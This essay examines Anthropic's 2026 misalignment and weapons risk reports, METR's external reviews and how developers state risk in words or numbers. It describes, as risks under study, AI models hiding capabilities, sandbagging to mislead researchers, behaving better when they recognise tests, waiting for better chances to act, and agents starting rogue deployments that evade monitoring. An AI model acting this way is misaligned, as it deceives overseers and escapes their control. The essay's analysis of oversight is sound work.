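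Anthropic has already left something important off a list in its analysis of biological weapons. Its February report did not consider the platforms on which contractors talk to models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

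Claim 8 has a similar weakness. Anthropic thinks few people would want to engineer a model that causes a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might tamper with a model for a much smaller purpose and cause a catastrophe by accident. The claim also limits how reassuring the conclusion can be, because the overall risk can't be lower than any of its parts. If the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the overall risk can't be "very low".

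### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic lists four limitations of its own, and each affects a particular part of the argument.

| Limitation | What it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes | Claim 1, and most of the claims that depend on it |
| Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger | The inference from earlier models, in Claim 3 |
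| Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | The alignment assessment, in Claim 3 |
| Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected | Claim 4 |

Anthropic also accepts elsewhere in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. So Anthropic and Mowshowitz agree about where the argument is weakest, but disagree about how much this should change the conclusion. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes a version of one of his objections and then carries on as if it hadn't. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

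None of the four limitations is about a missing pathway, although the contractor platforms show that Anthropic can miss things. An author could add a term to the sum for pathways nobody has thought of. Its size would be a guess, but leaving it out assumes that those pathways add no risk.

Mowshowitz's argument makes the warning about sudden change more serious. He argues that a model clever enough to see that a harmful plan would fail has a reason not to try it. It might try only when its chances improved, well after it first had the ability. Years of good behaviour by weaker models would then be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave, even if the weaker models had hidden nothing.

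### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organises its evidence in a simpler way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. It asks whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence as a detective might:

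- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could take
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. To judge the agents' means, METR (2026) gave them eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also tested whether agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the code, and found that they could finish some tasks that would take a person weeks. To judge motive, METR collected incidents and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user wanted and how deceptive it had been.

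METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but didn't have the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months.

Means, motive and opportunity correspond roughly to three of the arguments that Clymer and colleagues described: that a model can't cause a catastrophe, that it won't try, and that controls would stop it. A harmful deployment needs all three, so confidently ruling out any one of them is enough to rule it out. METR could rule out only the means for a robust deployment. Anthropic's August argument relies more on motive and opportunity, since most of its claims are about whether models are misaligned and whether safeguards would work. But Claim 1 is about means, so the argument also depends on something Anthropic's models can't yet do.

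METR's format is easier to follow and doesn't need a long chain of claims, but it covers less. A rogue deployment resembles only two of Anthropic's eight pathways, and a model could quietly do bad safety research without starting one. METR also didn't combine its findings into a probability, so they can't be compared directly with a figure such as 0.37%. In both formats, as with Carlsmith's premises, the parts are not independent. A model that gains the means to succeed may also become more willing to try, and better at avoiding the monitoring meant to deny it the opportunity.

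The way METR gathered its evidence limits what a reader can infer from it. Until they approved the use of their private information, companies could leave the pilot without public notice. They could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR announced such removals only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. But no company had the right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

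## Choosing the words and numbers that state the risk

In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "very low but not negligible". In August, after working through its eight claims, it called the risk "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", which had made it less certain.

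### What "low" means

Anthropic attached no probabilities to its risk terms in its February summary, and it used them loosely. It rated three of its four threats "very low" or "very low but not negligible" and the fourth "low", then wrote that all four risks were "low". Two examples came closest to giving a scale. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, and "highly plausible" if models worked with as little oversight as senior staff. Its models were somewhere between these two cases.

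In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz doubts that any strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". He would be inclined to call the risk "medium". Without a defined scale, readers can't tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the risk itself or only about the word for it.

A reader can infer that Anthropic was less comfortable in August than in February, but not whether it thought the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold. A rating can also stay the same when Anthropic thinks the risk has risen. In April, it kept the rating "very low" for Mythos Preview but described the risk as "higher than for previous models".

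Anthropic had also changed what it was rating. The February threat included harm a model does by accident, while the August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. In February the harm also had to make later "catastrophic outcomes" more likely, whereas the August wording, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) quotes, is "significantly harmful outcomes".

Uncertainty can still be a good reason to raise a rating. With the invented numbers for the eight claims, the total risk was 0.37% if models lack strong covert capabilities and 4.6% if they have them. If the company raised its probability that models have these capabilities from 1% to 10%, the overall risk would roughly double, from 0.4% to 0.8%, even though the arguments were the same. A published number would have shown readers the size of that increase.

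### How the press reported the change

Axios reported that Anthropic considered the risks low, but not as low as before. Its headline said that Anthropic "sees AI risks rising". Both descriptions are fair, but the first sounds reassuring and the second alarming.

Other outlets made mistakes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported the rating as a "very low" chance and described misalignment as one of the "smaller hazards", separate from catastrophic harms. Anthropic had listed misalignment because it could make a catastrophe more likely. Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) summarised that article and repeated the error. The Next Web called the rating a "number", although Anthropic had published only a word.

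OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributed the decision not to release Model 2 to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. But Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them.

Most coverage led with misalignment and paid less attention to the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised that rating from February's "very low" to "low" after discovering the gap on its contractor platforms. In ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the misalignment rating "moved up" while the weapons rating got a "downgrade", though both ratings had risen.

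### How people read words for probability

In 1951, the office of CIA analyst Sherman Kent wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what probability they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he proposed giving each term a fixed range. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points.

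The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines the terms it uses for probability. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries understood these terms. Participants tended to interpret them as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Even when participants could look at the definitions, only about a quarter of their interpretations fell within the panel's ranges. This rose to about 40% when the range appeared next to the term in the sentence. In Budescu's earlier American studies, people's interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. People who already worry about AI may likewise read more danger into a "low" risk than people who don't.

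Bonnie Wintle and colleagues got a larger improvement in 2019 with the terms that US intelligence agencies use. Their 924 participants interpreted the terms as officially defined 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the numerical range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up made little difference. So if a company defines "low" in an appendix, most readers will probably miss the definition.

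Words for small risks can lead people to greatly overestimate them. In a 2004 experiment, Peter Knapp and colleagues told heart patients about a possible side effect of their medicine, describing its likelihood with either the word "rare" or a number. European guidance uses "rare" for side effects that affect between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients. Patients who read "rare" put their chance of getting the side effect at 18% on average. Those who saw the number also overestimated the risk, but their average was 2.1%.

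Numbers also preserve information that words lose. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the categories that intelligence analysts use, and the forecasts became consistently less accurate. But a number alone can look like a measurement when it is a guess. Giving a range helps with that, and experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) suggest that it reduces trust only slightly. Vague verbal warnings about uncertainty reduced trust more.

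This evidence suggests that the best format is a word with a number beside it, but the usual scales are too coarse for catastrophic risks. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so a 0.5% risk of catastrophe gets the same label as a risk a thousand times smaller. A developer would need several categories below 1%, perhaps one for each power of ten.

### Six ways to state a risk

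Researchers and companies also state risk in ways that involve neither a rating nor a probability.

| Format | What it conveys | What it hides | Could events show it to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed or not | Whether promised safeguards apply | How close the model is to the threshold, and how large the risk is | Yes, if people can test the ability and the threshold stays fixed |
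| Verbal rating | A rough order, if one assessor rates similar things | The size of the risk | Not without a published scale |
| Numerical range | The size of the risk and how unsure the assessor is | Where the numbers came from | Over many forecasts, if each includes a best estimate |
| Personal p(doom) | How worried one person is | The definition, the deadline and any deference to colleagues | Almost never |
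| Joint statement | Who supports a position, and how many | How much the signatories disagree | Rarely, because most are about what people should do |
| Public resignation | That someone cared enough to leave | The probability, and often the evidence | Only any specific claims that come with it |

A company can change a threshold, though it looks like the easiest of these to check. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. By August it covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only "not crossed" in both reports would miss the change. Mowshowitz now expects companies to find a way around a threshold when a model that crosses it seems harmless, and to act on an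 obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed one.

A forecaster who gives a numerical range also needs to give a best estimate, because the Brier score is calculated from a single probability. If ranges alone were enough, a forecaster could answer 0% to 100% to every question and never be wrong.

A personal p(doom) often loses its details as it spreads. CBS News' headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no deadline, and "could" leaves it unclear whether the researcher meant that AI will kill everyone or only that it will be able to. Even a careful speaker may have two figures, as Hinton does.

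Joint statements get many signatures by leaving out details such as probabilities. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it. The statement still mattered, because afterwards it was hard to claim that no serious researcher was worried.

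In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anyone can check whether the government does so, but the outcome won't show whether the signatories were right about the danger, because they requested a policy and didn't make a forecast.

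A resignation is more convincing than a signature because the person gives up more, but its meaning is easy to dispute. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026. Nate Soares (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. Someone who resigns can avoid such a dispute by publishing their estimate of the risk as a probability, along with their reasons, as far as confidentiality allows.

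### Who gains from reassurance and from alarm

Anthropic has commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company grew out of the fear that AI could end humanity and is now public and worth $1 trillion.

A company selling shares also has a legal reason to warn people, because investors can sue if it hides a serious risk. According to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. That warning is compatible with a "low" rating, since a prospectus lists what might happen but not how likely it is. Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which makes those risks a reason to invest.

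Critics say that AI companies benefit from warning of catastrophe because the warnings make their products sound powerful and can lead to strict rules that are harder on small competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A leaked bill that Anthropic drafted offers some evidence about this accusation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would override so much state law that it might be no better than passing no bill.

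The draft suggests that Anthropic may seek rules that suit it, but not that its warnings are insincere. Many academic researchers with no AI product to sell also told AI Impacts that they took the risk of extinction seriously. Publicity can't explain why so many of them are worried, though it might explain how a company words a warning.

Soares makes nearly the opposite complaint, that AI leaders acknowledge a sizeable chance of disaster and then play it down. In September 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He may have become more optimistic since then, or he may consider 25% "not all that high".

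To decide how much to discount a statement, it helps to ask what the speaker would have said if the risk were different. Suppose a company would call its risk "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 80% of the time when it isn't. Someone who started at 50% should then be only 54% confident that the risk is low:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Anthropic's choice of "low" is slightly better evidence of candour than this, because the company thought it could defend "very low". Senior staff argued on both sides, according to a review by Claude that Anthropic published in the report. But both terms are reassuring, so moving from one to the other probably did the company little harm.

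### A sentence that events could contradict

Take the sentence "The risk of catastrophe from misalignment in our models is low." Almost nothing that happens could show it to be false. With invented numbers, Anthropic could have written this instead:

> We estimate a 0.02% chance (plausible range 0.001% to 0.2%) that between January 1 and June 30, 2027, Claude Mythos 5 or Model 2 will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage by acting in a way that nobody asked for. We estimate a 10% chance (5% to 20%) that one of them will, in the same period, break into another organisation's systems without anyone intending it. Our main evidence is that both models are bad at hiding their actions in tests, and that a search of 481 million transcripts found four break-ins and nothing worse. We would raise the first estimate above 0.2% if we caught either model deliberately deceiving our monitors.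 We would halve it if outsiders secretly trained harmful aims into ten models and our checks found all ten.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search. Unlike the old statement, the new one leaves out slow harm, such as a weakness that a model plants in its successor. Slow harm would need a separate estimate with a longer deadline.

Six months without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence about whether the 0.02% is right, so the statement also includes a more likely event. Suppose the company makes ten independent forecasts of 10% for such break-ins, and four of them happen. If 10% were right, four or more would happen only about 1.3% of the time. Readers would have good reason to think that the company underestimates the risk of break-ins, and some reason to doubt its 0.02% as well.

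## Having outsiders review the judgment

A company may need years of forecasts before it can tell whether it underestimates its risks. Outside reviewers can look for mistakes in its reasoning much sooner. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and its first review explains the process in detail.

### How a review works

Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its pilot sabotage report on August 20, 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team could read the passages Anthropic planned to cut from the public version. It also got a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of data from the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4, and could discuss all of this with Anthropic staff.

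METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Another was that training had never penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning, since a model penalised for that might learn to leave it out.

Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Even an honest company can easily get such an answer wrong, so reviewers need to ask for the evidence behind it.

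METR also wanted to know whether employees would give the same answers as their employer. Anthropic let it interview staff who hadn't seen the official responses, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's. METR couldn't verify some of what it heard, including Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

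The reviewers then listed each disagreement and graded it. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue made some claim less certain but didn't change the main conclusion, while a critical issue would probably overturn it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic fixed many of them, and the final review listed nine minor and three significant issues, a few of them new.

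Anthropic checked the review before publication because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but it made no changes. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would look for confidential information and not try to approve the conclusions.

### Rating the evidence and the conclusion separately

METR rated each major claim in the pilot report on three criteria. Adequacy of information measures whether the company explains its evidence clearly, without gaps that it could easily fill. Analytical rigour measures whether the reasoning supports the claim and the company is no more confident than it should be. Agreement measures whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

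| Anthropic's claim | Adequacy of information | Analytical rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical issues | Non-critical issues | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Sufficient | Non-critical issues | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Sufficient | Non-critical issues | Mostly agree |

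A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the evidence for it, as METR (2026) did in May when it found Anthropic's staff survey inadequate but still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. This is consistent if the reviewer has other evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a risk is low, and the company's evidence is 1.5 times as likely if the risk is low as if it isn't. The report alone would make the reviewer 60% confident. If the reviewer's own tests are 20 times as likely when the risk is low, the odds become 30 to 1:

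(1.5 × 20) / (1.5 × 20 + 1) ≈ 97%

The reviewer now agrees with the company, almost entirely because of evidence that the company didn't provide. A single overall rating would hide this.

### Three reviews of misalignment risk

In the October 2025 pilot, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, but its main disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that any effective plan to hide a deceptive motive would have to be formed without written reasoning, which it thought very unlikely. METR replied that the model might conceal a motive by instinct or because of its training, without planning to. People can likewise hide disappointment at a present without planning to.

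The two also disagreed about whether a misaligned model would gain anything by pretending to be less capable than it is. Anthropic thought it mostly wouldn't, because staff give an unreliable model less access and so fewer chances to do harm. METR thought a model might accept less access in order to mislead researchers about the trend in abilities while it waited for a better opportunity. METR considered this a minor issue for Opus 4, but the argument would matter more for a model hiding stronger abilities.

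METR was also unimpressed by trials in which auditors had found problems that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Those problems were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle one. METR still accepted the conclusion because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

Alongside METR's review, Bowman and colleagues published an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Internal reviewers don't have to negotiate for access, and they know which questions to ask. But they work for the company, so readers have more reason to worry that they share its assumptions. Having both reviews helps because outsiders and insiders are likely to miss different things.

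In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 substantially enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its biggest concern was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

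METR was more confident than it would otherwise have been because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model, and won't have it when it decides whether to release the next one. So Anthropic can't treat METR's agreement as proof that the same argument would justify another release.

By October 2026 METR was more critical. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report, and their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

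A year earlier, METR had judged the evidence for the pilot's main conclusion rigorous enough overall. METR agreed three times, so someone who read only the verdicts would miss how much the support had weakened. An argument based on models' limited ability also stops holding as the models improve, and Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied that acceleration from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic provided internal metrics from training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to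 the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
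|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't show that progress has doubled, and METR's judgment depends heavily on evidence the public hasn't seen.

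In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The newer unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. However, Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is.

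METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If that is right, Anthropic would still have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change was due to AI.

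METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. That makes the finding somewhat more credible, because the reviewers weren't confirming what they already believed.

### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

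Anthropic considers its automated research threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly the cause. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the baseline for the doubling is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic only has to expect progress at twice that rate, not observe it.

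In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report was less firm. As Brinsa recounts, the central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

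A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably think the result was 1.5. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so the company presented a result that was too close to call as a clear no.

In November, METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. In the document it filed with the US stock-market regulator to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

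Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but was speaking for herself, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her reading is strongest on the cause, because automation only has to be a plausible cause, and METR's estimate of 80% easily meets that standard.

It is less clear that progress has doubled in the required sense. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold is about overall capabilities. The comparison periods may also differ. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much was 20% above its average between March 2024 and October 2025, twice the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest pace (2 / 1.2). But Anthropic's expectations also count, and a company that says it may imminently meet the threshold is already close to expecting progress at that speed, so its position differs little from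 Cotra's.

Cotra and Anthropic also disagree about how much faster researchers have to work before progress doubles. In Cotra's rough model, they need to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. Because experiments also need computing power, the required gain in labour is about the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. In April, Anthropic's estimate had implied a fortyfold gain.

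Staff said in informal polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. If progress grows as a power of productivity, that answer gives two quite different results:

Anthropic's April estimate: 12^(ln 2 / ln 40) ≈ 1.6

Cotra's estimate: 12^(ln 2 / ln 10) ≈ 2.1

The same polls can therefore put Anthropic either well below a doubling or slightly above it. They are weak evidence in any case, because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel. METR gave the result little weight.

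### What the public can check

Anthropic has had different powers over different reviews.

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | A check for confidential information | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or remove any part | Nothing |
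| Research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Could remove any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the March 2026 review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report and other non-public material. METR combined these with its own measurements of Opus 4.6, which outsiders could examine without relying on Anthropic.

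The terms changed again in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set out beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories. This is a real improvement on a general right to veto, but Anthropic could still keep out a lot by interpreting the categories broadly.

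Reviewers can make hidden evidence less of a problem by describing it. In the pilot, METR judged the cuts Anthropic made to its own report by their scope, the reasons for them, whether they balanced secrecy and transparency fairly, and whether they affected any disagreement. METR found the cuts small and reasonable. At METR's request, Anthropic also summarised one set of cuts that mattered, about differences in ability between models.

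The November cuts were much larger. Anthropic told METR they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. METR had the right to state where its findings depended on missing evidence, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It still thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

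Anthropic has a good reason for the cuts. Publishing a method for faster AI research would speed up the whole industry, which is the danger the threshold is supposed to warn about. But the cuts also hide much of the evidence on whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold, a question in which the company has a commercial interest. Secrecy can also make a company look safer than it is. In October, examples left out of the public risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

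More people could check the evidence without making it public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full assessment. A second evaluator with the same access could also repeat the analysis and report whether they reached the same answer.

Some critics don't think METR is independent enough for its judgment to carry this much weight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

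METR's record is some evidence against the charge of leniency. It published a finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold after the company had told the public it hadn't, and it called the misalignment evidence far from adequate. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but bank examiners have government power behind them. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but can't make Anthropic stop using it. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

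### What other developers allow

In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's study of rogue deployments. Each company could decide what private evidence METR published, but METR said that none had removed anything important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers therefore had to take much less on trust than readers of the November assessment.

OpenAI had already filled in a similar assurance checklist for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025. METR has also red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens (units of model usage). METR therefore depends on the companies it reviews for its evidence and some of its tools.

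METR described the access Anthropic gave for the November work as unprecedented. Companies that allow more scrutiny will tend to have more of their problems published, so a lack of bad findings about a competitor may only mean that nobody has looked.

### A checklist for judging a review

1. What did the reviewers see? A review of a company's written report can find bad reasoning, but it can't show that the underlying data are right.
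2. Could the company block publication or remove material, and did it use that power?
3. How much would the conclusion change if you ignored the evidence you can't see?
4. Do the reviewers agree because of the company's evidence or because of their own?
5. Will their reasons still apply to the next model? Limited ability and months of safe public use may not.
6. Did the review change anything, such as a claim in the report or a safeguard?
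7. Who pays the reviewers and controls their access, and have they published findings that the company would have preferred to avoid?
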